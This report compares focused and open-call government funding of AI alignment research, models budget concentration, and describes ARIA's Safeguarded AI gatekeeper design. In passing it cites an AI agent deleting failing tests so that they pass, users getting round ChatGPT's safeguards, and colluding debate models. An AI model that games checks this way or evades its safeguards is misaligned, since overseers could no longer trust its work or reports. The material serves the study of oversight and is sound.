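# Government funding of AI alignment research: focused programmes and broad open calls

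## What focused programmes and open calls are, and who runs them

Government funding of AI alignment research is public money for work on getting advanced AI systems to reliably do what people intend. Most of it is recent, and governments have distributed it in two ways. A focused programme commits most of its money to one technical agenda, a line of research with a shared aim and method that the funder sets in advance. A broad open call is a competition in which the funder names a problem, invites proposals for many approaches to it, and selects among them by review. In the United Kingdom, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a focused programme, Safeguarded AI, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) held an open call, the Alignment Project. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also held an open call, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

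Each funder has a limited budget, so the comparison depends on when concentrating that money improves safety more than spreading it. Concentrating it is better if returns are convex, meaning that over some range each extra pound achieves more than the last, usually because work below a threshold achieves little. Spreading it is better if nobody can tell beforehand which agenda will succeed, since a funder that backs only one agenda loses its whole budget if that agenda fails. Both conditions plausibly hold for alignment research.

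### AI alignment and formal verification

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend, and also the research on that problem. It is difficult because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They adjust a system until its outputs score well on some measure, but what scores well can differ from what they wanted. For example, an AI agent asked to repair a piece of software so that it passes its tests can either repair the fault or delete the tests that fail. No test fails in either case, so a training process based only on that result rewards both equally. A programmer who reads the code will notice the missing tests, but when more capable systems do longer and more consequential work, people may not be able to check what the system did, or to undo it.

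According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, present methods for training and controlling AI will probably not be enough for future systems, and progress will need fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. Some groups work on interpretability (reading a model's internal computations), and others on control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned). In one project the Institute funded, researchers will test a training algorithm called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They want to find out whether that predictability lets developers steer a model towards aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

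Formal verification is a much older technique from mathematics and computer science. An engineer proves mathematically that a system meets a stated specification, and a computer checks the proof. For example, the specification for the software that controls a lift might be that the doors are never open while the car is moving. A tester could try a thousand journeys and still miss a combination of button presses that causes a fault, whereas a proof covers every combination. The engineer describes the states the controller can be in (moving or still, doors open or shut), then shows that the starting state is safe and that no permitted step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The guarantee applies only to the system as described, so if the engineer assumed that the door sensor always works, the proof gives no protection against a broken sensor.

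Applying this to AI is hard because somebody has to define "safe" in mathematical terms and describe the surroundings in which the AI system acts. Safeguarded AI grew out of an agenda called guaranteed safe AI, which aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees by using a world model (a mathematical description of those surroundings), a safety specification (the definition of "safe") and a verifier. This is one of many alignment agendas, and a funder that chooses it is betting that researchers can do for parts of the world what engineers have done for lifts.

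### Three kinds of funder

Parliament created ARIA in a 2022 Act to fund high-risk research, on the model of DARPA, the US defence research agency that financed the forerunner of the internet. The central figure in such an agency is the programme director, who designs a programme, chooses its teams and can redirect or stop their projects. ARIA's description of the job also includes building a community around the programme. The model relies heavily on one person's technical judgement, but it gives the person who notices a failed assumption the authority to act on it.

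AISI is a research body inside a government department. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Besides giving grants to outside researchers, it has its own staff who test advanced AI models and develop ways to reduce the risks. In July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government moved AISI from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the centre of government and divided that department's functions among other departments. AISI assessed applications to the Alignment Project in two stages, following its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The project's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

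The NSF, which Congress established in 1950, is the most conventional of the three. It pays for basic research across the sciences, mostly at universities, and does little research itself. It relies on peer review, in which outside experts rate each proposal and the agency's programme officers use those reviews to recommend awards. Many people therefore share the judgement, and they make most of the important decisions before the research starts.

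| Programme | Funder | Launch | Headline budget | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | 2023 | $20 million | Broad open call |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | 2024 | £59 million | Focused programme |
| Alignment Project | AISI, with partners | 30 July 2025 | £15 million, later over £27 million | Broad open call |

The figure for Safeguarded AI comes from *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. The Alignment Project's launch budget comes from Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The Alignment Project grew because companies and philanthropies added to it, so the headline sum is larger than the amount British taxpayers contributed. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the enlarged fund, according to the government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international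 coalition to safeguard AI development*.

### Four design choices

"Focused" and "open" describe how many research agendas are eligible for money. A funder also makes at least three other decisions: how many teams to pay, who picks them (a programme director, a panel of outside experts or the funder's own staff), and whether anyone can stop a stalled project or enlarge one that is going better than expected after the award.

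In practice, certain choices tend to go together. A DARPA-style agency usually combines a single agenda with a director who can reallocate funds, and a science foundation usually combines many agendas with expert review and grants that run to their planned end. Other combinations are possible. The clearest example is a small private funder, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which has a single agenda, keeping AI systems open to correction and shutdown by people, but spreads its money over several recipients. In its first round it divided $132,000 among eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of philanthropic funders. The average grant was $16,500.

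Conversely, a government can give all the money to one organisation for several lines of research. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI itself an additional £120 million for work that ranges from testing new models to developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Concentration by agenda is the extent to which a budget goes to few lines of research, and concentration by team is the extent to which it goes to few research groups, whatever their agendas. A funder with £60 million could give it all to one laboratory working on verification, or give £1 million each to 60 groups that all work on verification. Both plans depend on the verification agenda succeeding, but only the single laboratory could hire a large engineering staff or buy a great deal of computing time. A third plan would pay ten laboratories £6 million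 each to pursue ten different agendas, which gives up some scale to reduce the risk of backing only the wrong agenda.

The best plan depends on what creates the threshold. If the obstacle is the cost of equipment and engineers, the funder should support a few teams, which need not share an agenda. If the obstacle is that separate pieces of work are useless until they fit together (a specification language without a verifier, for example), the funder should support one agenda, which many teams can share if someone coordinates them. Funding 60 small verification groups with no coordinator is the weakest plan described here, because it carries the whole risk that verification fails and gains very little from concentrating on it.

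The power to choose what to fund can also be separated from the power to move money later. An open call could fund every winner for one year, then put the remaining money into the third of projects that had progressed furthest. It would still draw on many fields and use expert panels, and it would have much of the flexibility that people associate with programme directors. But it would need staff able to judge progress in many fields at once, and researchers might avoid questions that wouldn't produce results within a year. A focused programme could sign fixed contracts for its whole term and lose the ability to respond when its agenda runs into trouble.

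Private funders have gone furthest in placing decisions with a few people. At Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, the staff member who investigated a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one other person to approve it, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its grants cover many agendas, so fast decisions evidently do not require a single agenda either.

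### Public money beside other money

The three government programmes total about $135 million over several years, including private contributions, at the exchange rate implied by Transformer's conversions (about $1.34 to the pound). Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations) in 2025 alone, up from $168 million in 2024. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is more than the three programmes' combined budgets. The recipient is Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began.

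The amounts Manifund expects from 13 funders in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. This total is rough because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice where one funder gives through another. The list also covers AI safety in a broad sense, including AI governance and the welfare of AI systems.

Funding totals depend heavily on how broadly alignment research is defined. In July 2025 Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Coefficient's own figure for that year is 14 times as large, apparently mainly because it includes security and fieldbuilding. On Transformer's narrower count, the £15 million Alignment Project was a bigger commitment than the largest philanthropic funder's alignment grants for all of 2024. That comparison is now out of date,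 because the grant to Resolution alone is about 13 times the $12 million. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 total using the narrower definition, so the ratio of public to philanthropic money for alignment proper is uncertain, though philanthropy clearly provides more.

Company spending is harder still to measure, because most of it goes on work inside the companies' own laboratories. Their joint giving to outsiders has been modest. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, holds a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The one recent figure for internal work is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI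 Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The 6% applies only to the research part of that bill, so the dollar value of the safety work can't be calculated from these two figures. Still, a government grant of £1 million, the usual ceiling in the Alignment Project, seems small beside the resources of a leading laboratory.

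Coefficient Giving reports that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them, and that its own staff time limits its growth more than anything else does. If researchers are scarcer than money, a government that funds the same people as everyone else may mostly replace private grants or push up salaries. A public funder should therefore look for additionality, meaning research that would not have happened without its grant. An open call can achieve this by drawing in academics who have never worked on alignment, and a focused programme can do so by paying for a large, coordinated effort that private donors have passed over. Either claim needs evidence about what the researchers would otherwise have done, which a programme's headline budget does not provide.

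## A simple model of concentrating or spreading a research budget

Suppose a funder has £60 million and wants at least one research agenda to succeed. It can put all the money into one agenda or divide it among several. The better plan depends mainly on what an agenda costs, how likely it is to work at all, and whether the funder can move money after seeing early results. A small model with these three factors shows how large the difference between the plans can be.

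### The returns curve

If an agenda can work at all, let its chance of success be

p(x) = x^h / (x^h + k^h)

where x is the money spent on the agenda and k is the sum at which success is even odds. The steepness, h, sets how abruptly the chance rises around k. With k = £30m and h = 3, spending £15m gives a chance of 0.11, £30m gives 0.50 and £60m gives 0.89. The second £15m therefore adds more than three times as much as the first. The curve is convex until the chance reaches one third, which happens at about £24m, and after that each pound adds less than the one before.

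*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a Global Priorities Project essay on choosing between research problems, gives the reasoning behind such a curve. It treats a problem as unsolved until spending reaches some threshold, and solved after that. Since nobody knows the threshold in advance, expected success rises smoothly with spending instead of jumping at one point. On this reading, k is the funder's middle estimate of the cost of solving the problem, and h measures how confident the funder is in that estimate.

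To justify an h of 3, the funder would have to be 94% sure that the true cost lies between about £9.5m and £95m. The Global Priorities Project is mainly interested in problems where nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the cost. Its rough test is that no tenfold range holds more than 30% of the probability, which corresponds to an h of about 0.5. The curve has a convex part only if h is above 1. So if the threshold is the only source of convexity, a funder needs a fairly good idea of what an agenda costs before it can use convex returns as a reason to concentrate its budget.

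Some agendas will fail however much funding they receive, because they rest on a mistaken idea. In a comment below the essay, its author suggests multiplying by the probability that the problem is soluble. This example does the same for agendas, giving each a 0.3 chance of being viable. An agenda that receives x then succeeds with probability 0.3 × p(x).

### One agenda, two or five

If the funder divides £60m equally among n agendas, and each is viable or not independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

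1 − (1 − 0.3 × p(60/n))^n

With k = £30m and h = 3, a single agenda receives £60m, twice k, so p = 8/9 and the chance of success is 0.3 × 0.889 = 0.27. Two agendas receive £30m each, so p = 0.5 and each succeeds with probability 0.15. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85² = 0.28. Five agendas receive £12m each, so p falls to 0.06 and each succeeds with probability 0.018. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.09.

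With k = £5m, £12m is more than enough to give a viable agenda a good chance. Each of the five now succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.933 = 0.28, and all five fail with probability 0.72^5 = 0.19.

| Agendas funded | Money for each | At least one success, k = £30m | At least one success, k = £5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £60m | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2 | £30m | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 5 | £12m | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 9 | £6.7m | 0.03 | 0.88 |

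A single agenda can never do better than 0.30, because extra money does not make a mistaken idea work. The £30m column is close to the point where one agenda and two are equally good, at a k of about £31m. When k is £40m, the single agenda is ahead by 0.23 to 0.17.

The essay *concave and convex altruism*, about charitable spending, suggests funding a project up to the point where its average return per pound is highest. Dividing the budget by that amount gives a quick estimate of the best number of agendas. For this curve, the amount is k × (h − 1)^(1/h), or 1.26k when h = 3. That is £38m per agenda in the expensive case, so the budget covers one or two, and £6.3m in the cheap case, so it covers nine.

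A funder may not know which column applies. If it thinks £5m and £30m are equally likely, and the same figure applies to every agenda, funding one agenda gives an average chance of 0.28 and funding five gives 0.45. Spreading does better on average because it gains more in the £5m case than it loses in the £30m case.

Good judgement about agendas matters more when they are expensive. Suppose a programme director correctly judges that one agenda has a 0.4 chance of being viable and another has 0.3. With k = £30m, backing only the better one gives a 0.36 chance of success, and splitting the money gives 0.32. With k = £5m, splitting is still better, at 0.58 against 0.40. Backing only one agenda also depends on the director being right, and experts often disagree. Anadon, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Too Early to Pick Winners*, treat disagreement among experts on energy technology as a reason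 to diversify research spending.

### Paying for pilots first

So far the funder has committed all its money at the start. Suppose instead that it spends £6m on each of two agendas, learns whether each is viable, and puts the remaining £48m into a viable one. The probability that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The chosen agenda receives £54m in total, so p = 0.854 when k = £30m. The chance of success is 0.51 × 0.854 = 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the best plan without pilots.

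Four pilots would do better still. The probability that at least one of four agendas is viable is 0.76, and the £42m that the chosen one receives gives p = 0.73, so the overall probability is 0.56. With a fifth pilot it falls to 0.53, because too little money is left for the main effort. The best plan in the expensive case is therefore to fund four agendas at first, as an open call might, and then concentrate the remaining money on one, as a focused programme would.

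In the cheap case, two pilots followed by one large grant give 0.51, compared with 0.81 from funding five agendas outright. Pilots are useful when they cost little compared with the full project. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, similarly concluded that parallel work on US Air Force development projects was most clearly justified when the advance sought was large, the best design was uncertain, and prototypes were cheap relative to the whole system.

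Staging slows a project down, as an example of Nelson's shows. Scherer (2011) retells it in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* and adds a comparison. In the example, an air force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10m and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design turns out to be good, and finishing it takes another $50m and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100m and 50 months.

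- One prototype leads to an expected cost of $90m and 58 months.
- Two prototypes built at the same time lead to $88m and 50.8 months.
- Building up to three prototypes one after another, and stopping at the first good one, leads to $80.4m and 65.7 months.

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because the air force is less likely to be stuck with a bad design. Trying them one after the other is cheapest but slowest. For alignment research, the delay could matter a great deal. If pilots postpone the result by two years, and each year carries a 20% chance that it arrives too late to be useful, the 0.44 falls to 0.28, which is no better than splitting the money at once.

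Pilots can also mislead. Suppose each pilot gives the right verdict 80% of the time, for viable and non-viable agendas alike. An agenda passes with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and one that passes is viable with probability 0.24/0.38 = 0.63. The funder backs an agenda that passed if there is one, and otherwise picks one of the failures. It ends up with a viable agenda 43% of the time instead of 51%, and its chance of success falls from 0.44 to 0.36. If the verdicts are no better than coin tosses, the chance of success is 0.26, slightly lower than without pilots. Pilots match an immediate split when their verdicts are right about 56% of the time, so even fairly poor pilots are worth having if they don't cause much delay.

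That calculation treats errors in both directions as equally likely. In research, a lack of early results is probably the more common problem, and it is ambiguous. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who cannot tell whether an attempt failed because the approach was bad or because the problem is hard. If the difficulty is known, the best policy is to put a fixed amount of effort into each approach and never return to it. If it is unknown, failure on a second approach is evidence that the problem is hard, so the first approach's failure counts less against it. The best policy is then to return to the first approach and work on both before trying a third.

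A funder that closes a programme after two disappointing pilots can therefore substantially reduce its chance of success. Suppose a pilot shows progress in only half of viable agendas and never in a non-viable one. If the funder backs one of the two agendas even when neither shows progress, its chance of success is 0.35. Stopping in that case lowers the chance to 0.24 but leaves £48m for other uses.

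The wartime search for fissionable material is a real case in which judgements of competing methods changed. According to Scherer, American officials began with five methods, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100m, and took four into production. The rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but they proved intractable and officials cancelled the plant the following November. Officials were right that centrifuges would not be ready in time for the war but wrong about the method in general, which decades later became the preferred one in poorer countries.

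Some evidence suggests that public funders can recognise weak projects while they are under way. *Know when to fold 'em*, a study of risk management in public research funding, found that projects whose budgets or timelines managers had cut produced fewer short-term outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size. This is consistent with managers cutting the weaker projects, though the cuts may have caused part of the gap by disrupting the work.

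### Agendas that fail together

The gains from spreading in the table depend on the agendas being independent. If all five rest on one shared assumption, either all are viable or none are, and with k = £5m the chance of at least one success drops from 0.81 to 0.30. In the expensive case, funding two fully correlated agendas gives a 0.23 chance of success, lower than the 0.27 from funding only one.

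Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the same point with safeguards. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three that are cheap to adopt (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) share nearly all their weaknesses. Other pairs of techniques overlap much less. For example, debate between AI systems is vulnerable to collusion between the debaters, but editing a model's internal representations is not.

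Dung and Mai's analysis is exploratory, and it concerns how finished techniques fail rather than whether research succeeds. But it suggests that counting the agendas in a portfolio can be misleading, because ten projects on variants of human feedback may offer less protection than two with unrelated assumptions. They conclude that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over somewhat more reliable ones that fail in the usual ways.

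### Teams, other funders and partial results

The model applies the threshold to a research agenda, but it may apply to a team instead. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, compared the size of British university research groups with the quality scores that expert panels gave them in 2008. Average quality per researcher rose with group size up to a breakpoint and then levelled off. A group's total output, measured as quality times size, is therefore convex up to the breakpoint. They define critical mass as half the breakpoint size, or about 6 staff in applied mathematics and 13 in physics.

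Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, describe the transition at that size as barely noticeable and reject the idea that good research is impossible below it. They found three candidate breakpoints for computer science, at 11, 33 and 49 people, perhaps because the subject mixes theoretical and experimental work. The breakpoint for pure mathematics was four or fewer. These are correlations, and groups may also grow because they are strong.

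If a researcher costs £150,000 a year (an assumed figure), a group of 13 costs about £6m over three years. Team size alone therefore suggests that k is closer to £5m than £30m. A larger k would need another explanation, such as expensive computing or components that are useless until they fit together.

Spending by other funders can reverse the answer in the expensive case, making it better to spread the budget. Suppose philanthropists have put £20m into each of five agendas with k = £30m. The chance of at least one success is then 0.30 before the government spends anything. Adding all £60m to one agenda raises it to 0.46, but adding £12m to each of the five raises it to 0.59. Spreading does better because the philanthropic money has already taken every agenda through most of the convex range. A government that ignored that money would wrongly conclude that its £12m grants were far too small.

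This assumes that other funders keep their money in place. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that some safety funding replaces effort that visible warning signs would have prompted anyway, though ambitious alignment projects may be an exception. If £12m of public money leads a philanthropist to withdraw £12m, x does not change and the public grant adds no funding to that agenda. Convex returns also create the opposite risk, that several funders each hold back from an agenda that would be worthwhile only if all of them paid for it.

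So far the model has assigned value only to complete success. In practice, a failed attempt to verify an AI system might still produce a useful specification language, and an interpretability project might find one dangerous behaviour without explaining the whole model. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* considers research fields that contain many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt had argued in earlier work that expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of spending. Under that rule, going from £3m to £6m adds as much as going from £30m to £60m, which favours spreading money among equally promising agendas. A second success can also be valuable if it protects against different failures. Scherer finds that the case for parallel work is stronger when additional outcomes are useful and when projects running at the same time can learn from each other. Lessons that become available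 only when a project finishes favour working in sequence.

### Falling costs and falling need

AI progress can change k while a programme is running, for instance if AI systems take over work that once needed a large engineering team. Suppose k drops from £30m to £5m after the funder has spent £12m on two pilots. The funder could spread the remaining £48m over six new agendas and have a chance of about 0.87, even if it learned nothing from the pilots. A funder that had already spent everything on one agenda would stay near 0.30. A funder that expects costs to fall therefore has a reason to hold money back, unless results are needed soon.

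Progress can also remove the need for the work, because a company does it first or because the systems it was meant for become obsolete. ARIA cancelled a competition in Safeguarded AI because the need for it had fallen. In the model, this risk means multiplying each probability of success by the chance that someone will still want the result. If all agendas face the same risk, every plan loses value but the best plan stays the same. If the risk falls mainly on one agenda, it is another reason to spread the budget.

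### What an observer would need to measure

To apply the model to a real programme, an observer would need estimates of k and h for each agenda. The costs of comparable projects would help, as would forecasts that researchers recorded before the work began. A programme's total budget is a poor guide to k, since the funder may have set it for political reasons. The observer would also need to know whether the cost comes from a single team, shared equipment or the need to combine several teams' work.

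Viability is harder to estimate because one programme produces a single success or failure, which isn't enough to distinguish a 0.27 chance from a 0.44 chance. Expert forecasts are a substitute if the experts also judge which agendas would fail together. The accuracy of pilots is also hard to measure, because once a funder drops an agenda, nobody may find out whether it would have worked. To check, an observer could follow dropped projects that found money elsewhere, or a funder could continue a few rejected ones.

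The remaining quantities are what other funders have spent, how much they would spend without the public grant, what partial results are worth, and how quickly cost and need are falling. Records of applicants who narrowly missed a public grant would help to estimate how much other funders would spend without one. For staged programmes, the observer would also need to know when managers stopped or enlarged projects, what evidence they had at the time, and how much money was still uncommitted.

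## ARIA's Safeguarded AI as first designed

In 2024 ARIA committed £59 million to the idea that people could use very capable AI systems without having to trust them. An AI system would propose an action, such as a plan for running power stations, along with a mathematical proof that the action was safe. A much simpler program would check the proof before the system could act. David Dalrymple, the programme director, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety* (2024). The programme aimed to outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

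Dalrymple's starting point was that tests of AI systems can miss failures. Developers usually put a fixed set of questions to a model, or ask skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving, and neither method covers every input. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months but whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. The failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

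### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI replaces the list of test questions with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) mentions balancing an electricity grid as one use, and this example shows what each part does. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so a controller decides which power stations generate and when batteries charge.

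The world model has to cover the effects of any action the controller might take. For a grid, it would include the physics of power lines, the weather forecast and its likely errors, and the chance that a power station fails. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. Where a quantity is hard to predict, the model can give a range without assigning probabilities to the values in it, for example that evening demand will be between 30 and 40 gigawatts. The guarantee then has to hold for every value in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way.

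The safety specification has to use terms that the world model defines. Dalrymple's thesis contains an example that in words reads:

P(someone is harmed under the AI controller who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

On a grid, "harmed" might cover a patient whose home ventilator loses power. If the comparison with doing nothing means that nobody balances the grid, most people would lose power anyway, so the controller could cause many blackouts without breaking the rule. Engineers would need to compare the controller with the present control system instead.

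The verifier establishes that the controller meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. At level 7, a search would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8, which they consider the minimum for a strong guarantee, adds a measure of how much the search has left uncovered after a limited time. Level 9 gives a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read.

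Errors in the world model weaken any such guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the grid controller acts every five minutes and ε is one in a million. Model error could then add about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of failure over a day, and about 10 percentage points over a year (105,120 steps), which is a thousand times the limit in the specification above. To keep the added chance below 10⁻⁴ over a year, ε would have to be about one in a billion.

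### The gatekeeper

ARIA's "gatekeeper" was the system that would stand between a powerful AI and the outside world. Applied to a grid, the workflow in Dalrymple's thesis would go roughly as follows.

1. Engineers and the people whom the grid serves agree on acceptable risks. AI assistants of about human ability help them write the specification and turn scientific papers, measurements and expert knowledge into a world model.
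2. Every change goes into a shared record with a full history, like the ones programmers use for code, and people review it.
3. A more powerful AI system, perhaps far beyond human ability, trains a controller inside a secure facility. AI also searches for a proof certificate, which is the safety argument in a form that a simple program can check.
4. A proof checker, which engineers have itself formally verified, tests whether the argument holds for every starting condition in a stated family, such as any weather within the forecast range with any one power station out of service. If it doesn't hold, the software can return a counterexample for use in further training.
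5. A controller with a valid certificate goes into operation. A monitor compares data from the grid with the world model, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the two diverge.

The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so people can trust the checker without understanding the AI that found the proof.

In one version, the verifier checks before each action only that the backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If it can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over at once. This version doesn't require proving anything about the advanced controller as a whole, and each check covers a few minutes of grid behaviour instead of years, so the proof is far smaller.

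### The original parts and their budgets

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas (TAs), each meant to disprove a sceptical claim. TA1 (scaffolding) addressed the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The original TA2 (machine learning) addressed the claim that training an AI system to meet such a specification would cost too much to be competitive. TA3 (applications) addressed the claim that nobody would use the result.

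TA1 had four parts. In TA1.1, mathematicians would design a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple wanted it general enough to join models from different fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model. TA1.2 would turn the language into working software, and TA1.3 would build interfaces for experts who are not mathematicians. TA1.4 covered social questions, such as how to set a level of acceptable risk when people disagree. ARIA chose six teams for TA1.4, whose projects ranged from AI that follows the law to methods of combining people's safety preferences.

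| Part | Planned budget | Teams | Duration and review points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 (theory) | Up to about £7.8m | Several | Researchers could change problem every quarter or even every month |
| TA1.2 (software) and TA1.3 (interfaces) | £14.2m | 3–6 | 27 and 30 months, with a go/no-go decision after 12 |
| TA1.4 (social questions) | £3.4m, then £1m | 2–6 in the first phase | Up to 18 months, then a new call in late 2026 |
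| Original TA2 (machine learning) | £1m, then £18m | Up to 5, then 1 | 3.5 months of planning, a new competition, then two years of research |
| TA3 (applications) | £5.4m, then £8.2m or £8.4m | About 10, then 2–4 | Pilots to March 2026, then a new competition |

The TA1.1 figure is what remains of the £59 million after subtracting the other parts, so it is an upper limit and may include other costs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: TA3 Applications* (2024) gives both totals for the second phase of applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: TA1.4 Sociotechnical Integration* (2024) gives the amounts for the social questions.

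According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: TA1.2 Backend & TA1.3 Human-Computer Interface* (2025), the go/no-go decision would come after a year. Software teams would have to show that they had worked out in detail what the software must do, and interface teams would have to show that they could design and test a few interfaces. Teams that passed could expand. ARIA would redirect the others, or close their projects if it saw no way forward.

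The largest single award was for machine learning. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: TA2 Phase 1* (2025) explained that tools able to meet any specification could also meet a harmful one, so ARIA wanted the work done inside one non-profit with strong security and a board committed to the public interest. For-profit companies and universities could not host the work directly, but they could create an affiliated non-profit. *Safeguarded AI: TA2 Phase 2* (2025) also required the winner to bring at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA kept the option of funding nobody, and it later cancelled this part of the programme.

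The £1 million first phase of the original TA2 (machine learning) paid up to five teams to write research and governance plans. ARIA could learn from the plans which team was best prepared, but very little about whether the approach would work. The application pilots were closer to the staged funding in the simple model, because ARIA would see about ten fields in some detail before choosing two to four. Dalrymple had originally planned to fund applications last, but moved them forward when outside experts advised finding out early what users needed.

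ARIA looked for fields that scientists already understood well but where control was difficult because many parts interacted. It left out verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, although the programme later turned to cybersecurity.

### How the parts depended on one another

The schedule in ARIA's call for the machine learning organisation had the following handovers:

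- May 2026: the machine learning organisation approves the requirements for the software and interfaces.
- July 2026: ARIA reduces the applications to between two and four fields.
- September 2026: the theorists deliver the full specification of the language.
- August or September 2027: the software and interface teams finish, and the machine learning organisation takes over maintenance.
- End of 2027: the application teams deliver products or real pilots.

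A delay in one part would quickly have affected the others. The application teams would have had the finished software for about four months before their deadline, although they could have used prototypes earlier. The go/no-go decision on the software teams was due around June 2026, three months before the theorists were to finish the language. ARIA would therefore have had to judge those teams on their planning, without seeing whether they could implement the complete theory.

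Several groups worked on theory, and one application could fail without stopping the others. But there was only one machine learning organisation, and everyone depended on the same language. An example with invented probabilities shows why the lack of a second machine learning team was such a large risk. Suppose the language and the software each have a 0.8 chance of success, the machine learning 0.6, and each of three applications 0.5, all independently. The chance of at least one complete demonstration is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.34. A second machine learning team with the same chance of success would raise it to 0.47, but would cost another £18 million.

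The dependence also implies a high minimum budget. Under ARIA's planned budget, one complete demonstration needed up to £7.8 million for theory, £14.2 million for software and interfaces, £18 million for machine learning, and £2 million to £4 million for one application team, or about £42 million to £44 million in total. A funder with £30 million could have built the language and the software but not afforded the machine learning. A threshold of this kind produces convex returns. However, this threshold depends on ARIA's own choices, and a smaller team with a world model written by hand for one purpose might have demonstrated something useful for much less.

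Dalrymple expected success in any one of the three areas to be valuable even if the other two failed. TA1 teams had to publish their software under open licences, so other researchers could use it whatever happened to the rest of the programme.

### The case for concentrating the money

Dalrymple argued that very little research was aimed at quantitative guarantees, even by the standards of AI safety. A public grant was therefore likely to add to private funding rather than displace it. But Dalrymple also said the area was neglected because most people thought such guarantees were impossible or impracticable. If they were right, the agenda was unlikely to be viable.

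Shared infrastructure is a better reason to concentrate funding. A language, a proof checker and a set of interfaces are more useful when every team uses the same ones, and separate small grants would probably have produced incompatible tools. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most of the cost of this approach comes only once. Good specifications and verification methods would make each further AI system much cheaper to check, whereas developers have to repeat thorough testing for every new system.

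A working demonstration might also change what governments ask for. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to have to show that the systems are safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, but a regulator can hardly demand a guarantee that nobody has ever produced. Certificates could also help rivals who distrust each other, since each could check the other's proofs.

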